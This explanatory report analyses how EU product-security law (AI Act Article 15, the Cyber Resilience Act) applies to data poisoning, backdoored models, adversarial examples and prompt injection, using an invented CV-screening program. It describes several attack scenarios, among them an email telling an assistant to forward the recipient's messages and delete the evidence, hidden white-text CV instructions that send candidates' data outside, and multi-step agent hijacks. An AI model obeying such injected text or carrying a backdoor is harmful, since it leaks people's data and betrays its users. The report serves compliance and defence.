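# Showing that data poisoning and prompt injection are prevented under EU product-security law

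## What are the attacks, and how does EU product law work?

Data poisoning and prompt injection are attacks on software that contains machine learning. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Prompt injection is text that a language model wrongly follows as an instruction. Two European Union regulations require companies to deal with such attacks before they sell a product. Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems, which are systems in uses (such as recruitment) or products that the act lists. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity duties for hardware and software products in general. Both follow a method that the EU has long applied to toys and machinery, in which the company that sells a product must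 show that the product meets the legal requirements and must keep the evidence.

### How a model learns, and where an attacker can interfere

A neural network is a formula with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent a picture or a text and gives out other numbers, for instance a score between 0 and 1. Nobody writes the rule that leads from the one to the other. A training program starts with random weights, feeds in an example *x* whose right answer *y* is already known, and measures how far the network's answer lies from *y*. That distance is the loss. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. With θ for all the weights together, *f* for the network, ℓ for the loss on one example and η for the size of the step, each round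 of training over *n* examples is

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ), where L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ).

After many thousands of rounds, the weights fit the examples, and the manufacturer freezes the weights and ships the model. An attacker can target the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the weights θ, or the new inputs the model receives once it is in use.

Data poisoning corrupts the training examples. The training program works as intended, but it fits the bad examples along with the good ones. *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?* (Garberding, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. A user might notice that error, but a more careful attacker plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary test data will almost never contain the trigger, so the model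 passes its tests.

Model poisoning targets the weights or another ready-made component that a manufacturer gets from someone else. Suppose a company downloads a pre-trained model and adapts it to filter spam. If the publisher built a backdoor into the model, the company may ship a filter that lets through every message containing a certain phrase, even though the company's own training data were clean.

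An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the training or the weights. For example, faint noise on a photograph can make an image classifier report a different object. A linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, shows why small changes can do this. If the attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For an image of 10,000 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.01, that sum is 100, so a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raises the score by 1. That can move a borderline case over the threshold. Real networks are not linear, but for small changes in input many are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

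Prompt injection requires a language model, which is a neural network that reads text as short pieces, called tokens, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. Developers train the model further so that its continuations carry out requests. A product built on such a model combines the company's standing instructions, the user's request, and any document the model is to work on into one sequence of tokens. Special markers usually separate the parts, and developers train models to give priority to the company's instructions. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model has learned to follow them only from examples. No part of the program enforces the separation. A sentence in a document that looks like an instruction therefore reaches the model through the same channel as a real instruction.

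The injection is direct if the user types it. A customer might tell a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and approve a refund. The injection is indirect if the text is in a document or web page that the model reads on someone else's behalf. In Garberding's example, an attacker sends an email instructing the recipient's AI assistant to forward the recipient's last ten emails to the attacker and then delete the message. The victim has typed nothing unusual and may never see the text.

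### The difference from an ordinary bug

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in 2021, resembles prompt injection on the surface because in both cases software treats data as a command. Log4j is a tool that Java programs use to write log files, and millions of systems contain it. It looked for certain expressions in the text it was recording and acted on them, so an attacker who got the right string into a log could run code on the server. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the usual severity scale, but the maintainers could identify the feature responsible and remove it. They needed more than one release to get it right, after which any company could close the hole by installing the repaired version.

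A language model has no such line to delete, because its readiness to act on text is spread over billions of weights. That readiness is also what customers pay for. A poisoned classifier has no such line either, because its backdoor is a pattern in weights that it also uses for its normal task. Garberding writes that "AI vulnerabilities are not bugs" and compares the available repairs. Guardrails, which are filters around the model, take hours to add but only address the symptoms. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, takes days and reduces the risk without removing it. Full retraining takes weeks to months and "could work". Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a finished model, is still at the research stage.

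These are rough figures from a talk, and they fit large models better than small ones, because a company can retrain a small classifier in an afternoon. Retraining removes poisoning only if somebody has found the poisoned examples and left them out, and it does not give a language model a separate channel for instructions. But much of any AI product is ordinary code, including the code that decides what a model may do with an email account, and programmers can fix that code as they would in any other software.

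### From requirement to CE marking

The AI Act and the CRA both belong to the New Legislative Framework, as Jugel notes for the European AI Office in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*. The framework is a set of standard provisions for product laws. DG GROW (2024), the European Commission's department for the internal market, traces these provisions to a 2008 decision. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that sells the product under its own name, even if it didn't build every part. The AI Act calls the equivalent role the "provider".

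The chain starts with *essential requirements*, which state a result that the product must achieve but don't specify the technique. They are general because they cover products as different as door locks and payroll software, so the manufacturer must work out what they mean for its own product.

Article 13 of the CRA requires the manufacturer to carry out a *risk assessment*. It covers the risks from the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, taking into account where the product will run, what needs protecting and how long people will use it. The assessment must say which security requirements apply and how the product implements them. If a requirement does not apply, the manufacturer must justify that in writing. All of this goes into the technical documentation, which must exist before the product goes on sale.

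*Harmonised standards* make it easier to show that a product meets the law's requirements. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn the general requirements into detailed specifications. Once the Official Journal of the EU has published the reference of such a standard, a product that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, but only those. For attacks on AI systems, the relevant standard is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. It went out for comment in May 2026 and gives no presumption as a draft. Manufacturers may also show compliance with the requirements directly, without using standards, but this takes more work and leaves more room for dispute.

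*Conformity assessment* is the check before sale. The CRA describes it as "verifying" whether the requirements have been fulfilled, while the AI Act uses "demonstrating" in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act. Depending on the product, the manufacturer either does the check itself, which the laws call internal control, or brings in a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. For recruitment systems, the European Commission's *Article 43* page gives internal control as the procedure, with no notified body. That page still has the wording from before the July 2026 amendments, so a manufacturer should check the amended article before relying on it.

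If the check succeeds, the manufacturer draws up the *EU declaration of conformity*. This document states that the manufacturer has demonstrated that the product meets the requirements, and by drawing it up the manufacturer takes legal responsibility for the product's compliance. The manufacturer then adds the *CE marking*, the two letters familiar from household appliances. For software, the CRA lets the manufacturer put the marking on the declaration or on the product's website. After an internal control, the marking is the manufacturer's own statement and doesn't require anyone outside the company to have examined the product, though buyers sometimes mistake it for a public authority's seal.

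Outsiders become involved later, through *market surveillance*, in which authorities in each member state can demand the documentation from the manufacturer. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not meet the requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it. The CRA requires the manufacturer to keep the documentation for at least ten years after the product goes on the market, or for the period in which it must handle vulnerabilities if that is longer. The evidence therefore has to convince outsiders who may read it years after the engineers who wrote it have left.

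Most of these rules do not apply yet. The high-risk rules will apply to recruitment and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The earlier date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed it. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The main duties of the CRA will apply from 11 December 2027, but its duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026.

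### An invented product: the CV-screening program

From here on, this report uses one made-up product as its example. A manufacturer sells a program that helps employers sort job applications. Recruiters install it on their own computers, and it relies on a cloud service that the manufacturer developed and runs. The cloud service uses two models. One is a small classifier that the manufacturer trained on 100,000 past applications, each consisting of a CV and a recruiter's decision on it. It reads a new CV and suggests "invite" or "reject". The other is an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download), which the manufacturer did not train. It summarises CVs, answers the recruiter's typed requests, and can send email, for instance to ask a candidate for a missing certificate. The recruiter sees the suggestion and the summary side by side and makes the decision.

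Both laws apply to this design. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a list of worked examples, classifies tools that score or rank CVs for recruiters as high-risk, even where recruiters can override the result, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A program that only organised CV contents in a searchable database would be exempt, so the "invite" or "reject" suggestion is enough to make this design high-risk.

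The CRA covers the program because users install it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's final guidance, explains that the act covers software that users obtain and run on their own equipment, and generally excludes applications that they reach only through a browser. The cloud part is also covered, because the manufacturer developed it, it processes data remotely, and the program could not do its job without it. If the company had sold the same service only as a website, the AI Act would still apply but the CRA probably would not. The company also remains responsible for the model it downloaded, because the guidance, as Addleshaw Goddard reports it, treats a company that assembles components into a new product under its own name as the manufacturer of the whole product.

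The attacks enter the program at different points:

| Attack | Point of entry | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The 100,000 past applications, before training | The classifier suggests "invite" for any CV that mentions a certain non-existent diploma |
| Model poisoning | The language model, before the manufacturer downloads it | CVs with a trigger phrase always get a glowing summary |
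| Adversarial example | A new CV, as the classifier reads it | A few swapped synonyms turn "reject" into "invite" |
| Direct prompt injection | The box in which the recruiter types | The model emails out CVs that the manufacturer's instructions told it to keep confidential |
| Indirect prompt injection | A new CV, as the language model reads it | White text on a white background makes the model send other candidates' details to an outside address |

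Every CV goes to both models, so an applicant can put an adversarial example for the classifier and an injection for the language model in a single file. The classifier produces a score and cannot follow instructions, so the injected text affects it only as extra words in the CV. An adversarial example can cause a wrong suggestion, which an attentive recruiter may catch, whereas an injection can make a language model with access to email send personal data out of the company before anyone has read the summary. It is also hard to define which CVs count as adversarial examples, since honest candidates often reword theirs to suit a post.

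Applicants also wrote the CVs in the training set. An outsider who sent in 100 doctored applications over the years would have supplied 0.1 per cent of the set, but recruiters would have chosen the "invite" or "reject" label for each. If the manufacturer later retrains the classifier on applications the program has handled, a CV that once fooled the classifier may become a training example, with "invite" recorded as the right answer.

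## What does the law require?

Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers attacks against high-risk AI systems. It sets a general result that the system must achieve, requires technical measures suited to the risk, and lists attacks that those measures must address. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) quote the paragraph in full in *Regulating AI Agents*, but they doubt that the list suits AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. The CRA's requirements do not mention AI, but several apply to a model as much as to any other software.

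### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

High-risk AI systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their "use, outputs or performance". The act does not define "resilient". In ordinary English, a resilient system withstands an attack or recovers from it, but need not be immune. Use, outputs and performance cover different harms in the CV-screening program. An injection that makes the language model email other candidates' details alters the program's use. Synonym swaps that change a decision from "reject" to "invite" alter an output. Poisoned training data that make the classifier worse at judging every CV alter its performance.

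The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is narrower. It fits an applicant who hides text in a CV, because the applicant is an outsider with no permission to steer the result. It fits a recruiter who types a direct injection less well, because the recruiter is an authorised user. Permission to use the program arguably doesn't include permission to override its rules, but the wording doesn't settle this. An employee of the manufacturer who tampers with the training data is hardly a third party.

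The duty covers only attempts that exploit "system vulnerabilities". A system includes more than its model, so the duty also extends to carelessly written ordinary code, such as an email function that accepts any address.

The second sentence requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a filter that is good enough for a program that only displays summaries may be too weak for one that can also send email. Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 of the same article, on errors and faults, also requires organisational measures. A line in the manual telling recruiters to watch out for odd CVs would therefore probably not be enough.

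For vulnerabilities specific to AI, the solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the listed attacks. The act defines none of these five verbs. On a workable reading, preventing an attack means stopping it from succeeding, detecting it means noticing it, responding to it means limiting the damage while it is going on, resolving it means removing the cause, and controlling for it means reducing the effect of whatever remains. For three of the listed attacks, the table gives one possible measure per verb, though some of these measures work much better than others.

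| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Take training applications only from known employers | Choose a publisher that documents how it trained the model | Include reworded CVs in the training set |
| Detect | Search the training set for rare phrases that always go with "invite" | Test the model on texts that contain unusual phrases | Flag CVs whose score jumps when a synonym changes |
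| Respond | Switch off the classifier's suggestions | Switch to a different model | Pass the CV to the recruiter without a suggestion |
| Resolve | Delete the poisoned applications and retrain | Replace the model for good | Retrain the classifier on the CVs that fooled it |
| Control | Leave the decision to the recruiter | Give the model access only to what it needs | Have people recheck a random sample of suggestions |

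"And" joins the five verbs, so a manufacturer that has a strong filter but cannot detect attacks that get through has met only one of the five requirements. The next section covers how far "where appropriate" loosens this.

The list has two more entries, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". In a confidentiality attack, someone gets a model to reveal information it should keep secret, for instance by querying the classifier until they can tell whether a certain person's application was in the training set. Model flaws are weaknesses rather than attacks, presumably ones that an attacker could use, and the phrase is broad enough to cover almost anything the other entries miss.

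### Which systems the duty binds

Article 15 binds only high-risk systems. It doesn't cover a shop's chatbot, even if customers can easily trick it into giving a refund. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate cybersecurity duty under Article 55, but that duty protects the model and the computers that hold it. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss the duty mainly as a safeguard against theft.

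The boundary is less clear for general assistants, which can rank CVs whether or not the vendor had recruitment in mind. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A vendor could therefore come under Article 15 without intending to make recruitment software. The scope clause in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established.

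### Whether the list covers prompt injection

Prompt injection is not on the list. The nearest entry is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", with adversarial examples and model evasion in brackets.

Suppose white text in a CV tells the language model to praise the applicant. The CV is an input, the applicant designed the text for this purpose, and the resulting summary misdescribes the CV, which is a mistake on any reading. Now suppose the text instead tells the model to email other candidates' details to an outside address, and the model writes a correct command to do so. It has followed an instruction accurately, as it was trained to do, so someone who reads "mistake" narrowly could deny that it made one. The terms in brackets support the narrow reading because they come from research on classifiers, where every input has a right answer and any other answer is a mistake.

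The broader reading seems better. The model's task was to summarise a document, so treating part of the document as an order is a mistake about that task, even if the model carries out the order perfectly. The model also fails by its developers' standard, because they trained it to put the manufacturer's instructions first.

This matters less than it might seem. The list is not exhaustive, because it follows the words "shall include", and indirect injection falls under the opening sentence anyway, as an outsider's attempt to alter the system's use or outputs. Direct injection may fall outside that sentence, because the recruiter may not be an unauthorised third party, but the entry on inputs is not limited to such parties. No court can have ruled on whether a manufacturer broke this duty, because it does not apply until December 2027. Even so, a manufacturer would be taking an unwise risk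 if it left injection out of its file merely because the act does not name it.

### The objection about agents

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that Article 15 is broad enough to reach many attacks, but object to its list because the entries concern tampering at particular points, namely the data, the model or an input. An attacker who has taken over an agent may make it pursue a harmful plan over a long time or combine individually harmless actions. Suppose the CV-screening program kept notes from one CV to the next. One doctored CV could make the model copy names into its notes and another could make it attach the notes to a routine email, and a check on each step might find nothing wrong.

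In their view, the rest of the act helps only partly. The provider must assess reasonably foreseeable misuse under Article 9 and tell customers about known risks, but it can do this well only if the maker of the underlying model has disclosed enough. Customers must follow the instructions for use but have no duty to anticipate new ways of hijacking an agent.

The objection is strong against a manufacturer that treats the list as a complete checklist, but weaker as a claim about what the list leaves out. In one of the article's examples, attackers hid instructions in a website, and Google's Antigravity agent read them and sent out a user's credentials and code. Those instructions were an input designed to mislead a model, so the list covers the start of the attack. It does not specifically address how much the agent can access and do once misled, which the CRA covers more fully.

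### The CRA requirements that bear on a model

Annex I of the CRA has one part on the product and another on how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. Part I starts with a general requirement for "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". It then lists thirteen specific requirements, which apply where the risk assessment shows they are relevant.

The best-known requirement is that products must come onto the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" describes a language model's tendency to follow injected text fairly well. But the definition refers to the product, not the model inside it, so the same model may make one product vulnerable and not another. Whether the weakness is also "exploitable" depends on practical conditions,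 which the next section examines.

The integrity requirement obliges the product to protect data, commands, programs and configuration against manipulation "not authorised by the user", and to report corruption. A file of weights is certainly data, so the requirement covers it even though it is debatable whether the file is also a program, given that the CRA defines software as computer code. This requirement would apply most directly if an intruder broke into the cloud service and swapped the classifier's weights.

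The integrity requirement is harder to apply to the 100,000 applications used to train the classifier, because they were on the manufacturer's computers before the product existed. According to the preamble in the European Union's September 2024 text of the CRA, the rules for remote data processing do not require a manufacturer to secure its networks as a whole. But the manufacturer must still develop and produce the product in line with Part I, so a backdoor that reached customers through poisoned data could breach the general clause. If the cloud service later retrains the classifier on applications it has handled, those applications are data that the product processes, and the integrity requirement fits much better. Article 15 avoids this difficulty because it explicitly covers attacks on the training set, wherever the set is kept.

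The phrase "not authorised by the user" makes protection against prompt injection depend on who supplies the injection. Suppose a recruiter asks a system to summarise a CV, and hidden text in the CV makes it send an email. The recruiter did not authorise the email, so sending it looks like a breach of integrity, even though the hidden text added a command rather than altering one. If the recruiter typed the injection, the user authorised it, and this requirement gives no protection.

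The CRA also requires manufacturers to "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces". An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can get something into a system. The manufacturer could shrink it by passing the language model only the text that a human reader would see, and by not letting the model open links in a CV. An applicant could still write an instruction in the CV's visible text.

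The design must also "reduce the impact of an incident" when an attack succeeds, which implies that the legislators expected some incidents to happen. In the CV-screening program, the manufacturer could have the recruiter approve each email before it is sent. Data minimisation, another of the thirteen requirements, also reduces the impact. It limits processing to the data necessary for the intended purpose, and a model does not need a second CV to summarise the first. If the model processes one CV at a time, an injection in that CV cannot make it send anyone else's details.

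Other requirements support these. Access controls keep outsiders away from the weights and the training pipeline. Logs of relevant internal activity let the manufacturer find out which CV triggered an email, though the user may opt out of logging. Security updates let the manufacturer replace a poisoned classifier that a customer is using.

Part II covers the manufacturer's processes. The manufacturer must list the product's components in a machine-readable file called a software bill of materials, test the product's security regularly, remedy vulnerabilities without delay and enforce a policy for receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders. It must do this throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected time of use if that is shorter.

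### How compliance with the CRA counts for Article 15

Without a link between the two laws, the manufacturer would have to prove the cybersecurity of the CV-screening program twice. Article 12 of the CRA provides the link, in four steps:

1. The product falls within the scope of the CRA and is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.
2. The product meets the requirements in Part I of Annex I.
3. The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements in Part II.
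4. The EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15.

If all four hold, the law deems the product to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The manufacturer still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements in the same article separately.

The last step removes much of the benefit that the others seem to give, because a manufacturer must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires in order to be exempt from proving compliance with it. A company that met every CRA requirement for ordinary software, with encryption, access control and prompt updates, but never looked at its training data would not qualify for the exemption. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77*, a page with that part of the AI Act's preamble, supports this reading. Under the recital, the CRA risk assessment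 for a high-risk system should consider attempts by outsiders to alter the system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. A preamble is not binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

The manufacturer can still use one risk assessment for both laws, because Article 13 of the CRA allows the cybersecurity assessment to form part of the one the other law requires. The same tests and descriptions can support both claims.

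It is less obvious how a declaration of conformity can demonstrate anything. The CRA's template includes the product's name, the manufacturer's address, a statement of conformity, references to standards and a signature. It has space for additional information but no field for test results. The proof must therefore be in the technical documentation, which contains the risk assessment, the test reports and, where the manufacturer has not applied standards, a description of its own solutions. A careful manufacturer would state in the declaration that it covers the Article 15 level of protection and name the documents that demonstrate that protection.

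The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change the wording of Article 15 of the AI Act. It added a paragraph to Article 42 that repeats the link between that Act and the CRA, so that readers of either law can find it. The preamble to the Omnibus describes the rule as applying where the declaration "covers" the Article 15 requirements. The stricter word "demonstrated" still applies, however, because the new paragraph refers back to the conditions in Article 12 of the CRA, which use that word, and the preamble states that the relationship between the two laws should stay as it was.

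### Which assessment procedure applies

A product that qualifies under Article 12 of the CRA goes through the AI Act's conformity assessment, which also covers the CRA requirements. For recruitment systems, that assessment is internal control, so the CV-screening program does not need a notified body. The EU's amending law did not change the rule for recruitment systems. It replaced only the third paragraph of Article 43 of the AI Act, which covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

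An exception covers products that the CRA classes as important, such as password managers, browsers and firewalls, or critical, such as smartcards. If such a product is also a high-risk AI system for which the AI Act allows internal control, the CRA's own procedures, which may involve an outside body, can still apply to the CRA requirements. The CV-screening program's core function is not on either list. Including a listed component, such as software for managing logins, does not by itself change the procedure for the whole program.

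### The dates now in force

The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), stand-alone systems such as the CV-screening program must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products under EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. The firm adds that the delay "does not materially reduce the work required".

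The new paragraph in Article 42 became applicable earlier, on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026), an entry in a database of policy changes. It has had no practical effect so far because neither Article 15 nor the CRA's product requirements apply yet.

Article 15 applies nine days before those CRA requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that first sold the CV-screening program on 5 December 2027 would have to meet Article 15 but could hardly issue a declaration under the CRA, which would not yet require one. It would therefore have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

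A high-risk system sold before 2 December 2027 comes under the act only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending law, once one unit has been lawfully sold, the manufacturer may go on selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. If public authorities are the intended users, the provider must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

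The CRA likewise exempts products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 until they undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance with Part I or alters the intended purpose. Retraining a classifier might count, for instance if the new version were easier to fool. The duty to report attacks already applies to these older products.

### Products outside one law or both

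The two laws have different gaps, as the table shows for products that contain AI.

| Product | Article 15 of the AI Act | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening program that recruiters install | Yes | Yes |
| The same service, offered only as a website | Yes | Generally no |
| Shopping assistant that customers install, not high-risk | No | Yes |
| Medical device with high-risk AI | Yes, from August 2028 | No |
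| Car with AI in a safety component | Not directly | No |
| Industrial machine with AI in a safety component | Not directly | Yes, if it connects to a device or network |

The CRA regulates products, so it generally doesn't cover pure online services. For cloud services, its preamble refers to another EU cybersecurity law, the NIS 2 Directive, which covers cloud providers of medium size and above. The CRA also excludes medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which have their own rules, and products made exclusively for defence or national security.

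A maker of medical AI must therefore meet Article 15 without relying on Article 12. The amending law may reduce that duty, because it requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equivalent protection and the AI Act's requirements can be limited. The AI Act mostly leaves cars, and since July 2026 machinery, to their own product laws, which are to include corresponding requirements. Those for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

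The United States also has cybersecurity rules for medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, and must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. Section 524B does not name any attacks on AI. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) names several, including data poisoning and model evasion, but its recommendations are not binding, whereas the EU names these attacks in binding law. The FDA can examine the evidence before it lets a device onto the market, as notified bodies do for riskier medical devices in the EU, but nobody outside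 the company has to review the CV-screening program's file before sale.

### Fines

Under the CRA, a manufacturer that breaches Annex I or its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties, including those in Article 15, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act's limit is the lower of the two figures. The Digital Omnibus did not change these amounts, but it extended the rule for smaller companies to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms.

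The difference is large for a small manufacturer. Suppose the maker of the CV-screening program has 150 employees and a turnover of €40 million. Under the AI Act, its maximum fine for a breach of Article 15 would be 3 per cent of turnover, which is €1.2 million. Under the CRA, the maximum would be €15 million, because that is higher than 2.5 per cent of turnover (€1 million). The authorities must take into account the company's size and the gravity of the breach, so the actual fine could be lower.

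The CRA sets a separate fine of up to €5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request. A manufacturer that leaves failed tests out of the file it hands over could incur this fine even if its product meets the requirements.

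## What do “prevent” and “where appropriate” mean?

Before testing a product against Article 15(5) of the AI Act, a manufacturer must decide what would count as a failure. Suppose a tester hides instructions in 400 CVs, and one of the CVs makes the screening program email another candidate's file to an outside address. The act requires measures to "prevent" such attacks, "where appropriate", but doesn't explain either expression. Lawyers could read "prevent" in at least four ways, which lead to different verdicts on the same test result.

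| Reading of "prevent" | What the manufacturer must show | Verdict on one leak in 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No attack ever succeeds | Every attack fails | Breach |
| Recognised measures are in place | The product has the defences that experts recommend | No breach, if it has them |
| Success is rare enough | Attacks succeed less often than a set level | Depends on the level |
| Residual risk is acceptable | What remains is tolerable for this use, given how likely and how bad it is | Probably a breach, because the file holds personal data |

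### Which reading fits the text

The act's wording counts against the strictest reading of "prevent", under which no attack may succeed. Everyday usage supports that reading, since nobody would say that a lock prevented a burglary if the burglar got in. But the act requires *measures to* prevent attacks, and a seat belt is a measure to prevent injuries even though some people who wear one still get hurt. The same sentence requires measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, which would be pointless if every attack failed. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to reduce the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all the measures, to a level "judged to be acceptable", so the legislators expected some risk to remain. The CRA is no stricter in this respect, since the preamble to the European Union's 2024 text gives its aim as products with "fewer vulnerabilities".

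The opening sentence of Article 15(5) requires the system itself to be resilient, which is hard to reconcile with a duty only to have recognised measures. If any applicant can get past the program's filter by rephrasing a sentence, the program is not resilient, however many experts recommend the filter. A duty to have recognised measures would be easier to apply, because the manufacturer would know in advance what to install and an inspector could check that it was there. Lawyers also know such duties well. A doctor, for example, must treat a patient properly but does not owe the patient a cure.

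There is also no official list of measures to follow yet. The European standard on AI cybersecurity is still a draft. The Official Journal had listed no harmonised standards for the CRA by late July 2026, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. Recognised measures still matter, because Article 8 of the AI Act requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A manufacturer that leaves out a defence that all its competitors use will need a good reason.

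Article 15 contains no number, but its duty could still be read as a maximum success rate for attacks. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so the legislators had rates in mind. "Prior defined" means that the manufacturer may not choose the threshold after seeing the results. However, a rate alone leaves out the harm. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, the employer may waste an interview when the result is a summary that is too flattering, but the manufacturer has a serious data leak when the result is that a stranger's file is sent out.

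The residual-risk reading takes both into account and fits the two laws best. The wording of Article 9 supports it, as does the CRA's definition of a cybersecurity risk, which combines the size of a loss or disruption with its likelihood. The obvious worry is that a manufacturer judging its own product will find almost any risk acceptable.

The Commission's final guidance on the CRA limits that freedom, as the security firm SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains. A manufacturer must measure the remaining risk against the level of cybersecurity appropriate to the product's use, its users and what needs protecting. It cannot justify leaving a risk in place by cost, commercial strategy or its own appetite for risk alone. It also cannot use a vague disclaimer to pass a design problem on to the customer. In SCHUTZWERK's example, a note telling customers to operate a product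 only in trusted networks does not replace a login on its control interface. The guidance is not binding and applies only to the CRA, but allowing more latitude under the AI Act would be odd, since one declaration is supposed to cover both.

The sensible interpretation is therefore that the remaining risk must be acceptable for the use. A success rate can express the likelihood component of that risk. The recognised measures are a minimum, and the manufacturer needs a reason to do less.

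### What "where appropriate" excuses

The words "where appropriate" appear in the sentence about vulnerabilities specific to AI, but not in the opening sentence, which requires resilience. A manufacturer can therefore omit a particular measure where it is not appropriate, but the system must still be resilient.

"Where appropriate" is easiest to apply when an attack cannot happen. The manufacturer trained the small classifier from scratch, so measures against a poisoned pre-trained model are not appropriate for it. They are appropriate for the language model, which the manufacturer downloaded. The manufacturer never had the language model's training data and cannot search it for doctored examples, so it has to address that danger by examining the finished model.

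A measure may also take far more work than its benefit justifies. At three minutes each, rereading all 100,000 past applications would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. A program could search the same applications for rare phrases in an afternoon. The manufacturer can reasonably do only the search, unless it turns up something suspicious or a breach has given outsiders access to the data.

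A manufacturer cannot ignore prompt injection just because no known training method reliably stops a language model from following injected text. If a measure were not appropriate whenever nobody knew how to make it work, manufacturers would be excused from addressing the attacks that are hardest to stop. Even if preventing an attack inside the model is impossible, the manufacturer can still detect some attempts, respond to them and limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, Article 9 is an obstacle to selling the product in that form.

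The manufacturer would be wise to justify in writing every measure it leaves out under Article 15(5), as with CRA requirements that do not apply. An inspector who finds no entry for data poisoning cannot tell whether the manufacturer deliberately left out measures against it or overlooked them.

### Ludvigsen's argument that nobody knows how to comply

Ludvigsen (2025), a law lecturer at Durham with a doctorate in security and law, is more pessimistic in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*. Ludvigsen reads Article 15(5) as a mandate that all attacks unique to machine learning "should be prevented where appropriate", but says it is "unknown" how anyone will comply, because several of these attacks are hard technical problems. Ludvigsen argues more broadly that language models inherit the weaknesses of machine learning, including data poisoning, that outsiders mostly cannot inspect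 them, and that they give wrong answers too often. Ludvigsen concludes that language models cannot satisfy the AI Act, the CRA or the NIS 2 Directive, and suggests surrounding them with other systems, going beyond the legal minimum, or not using them for certain tasks.

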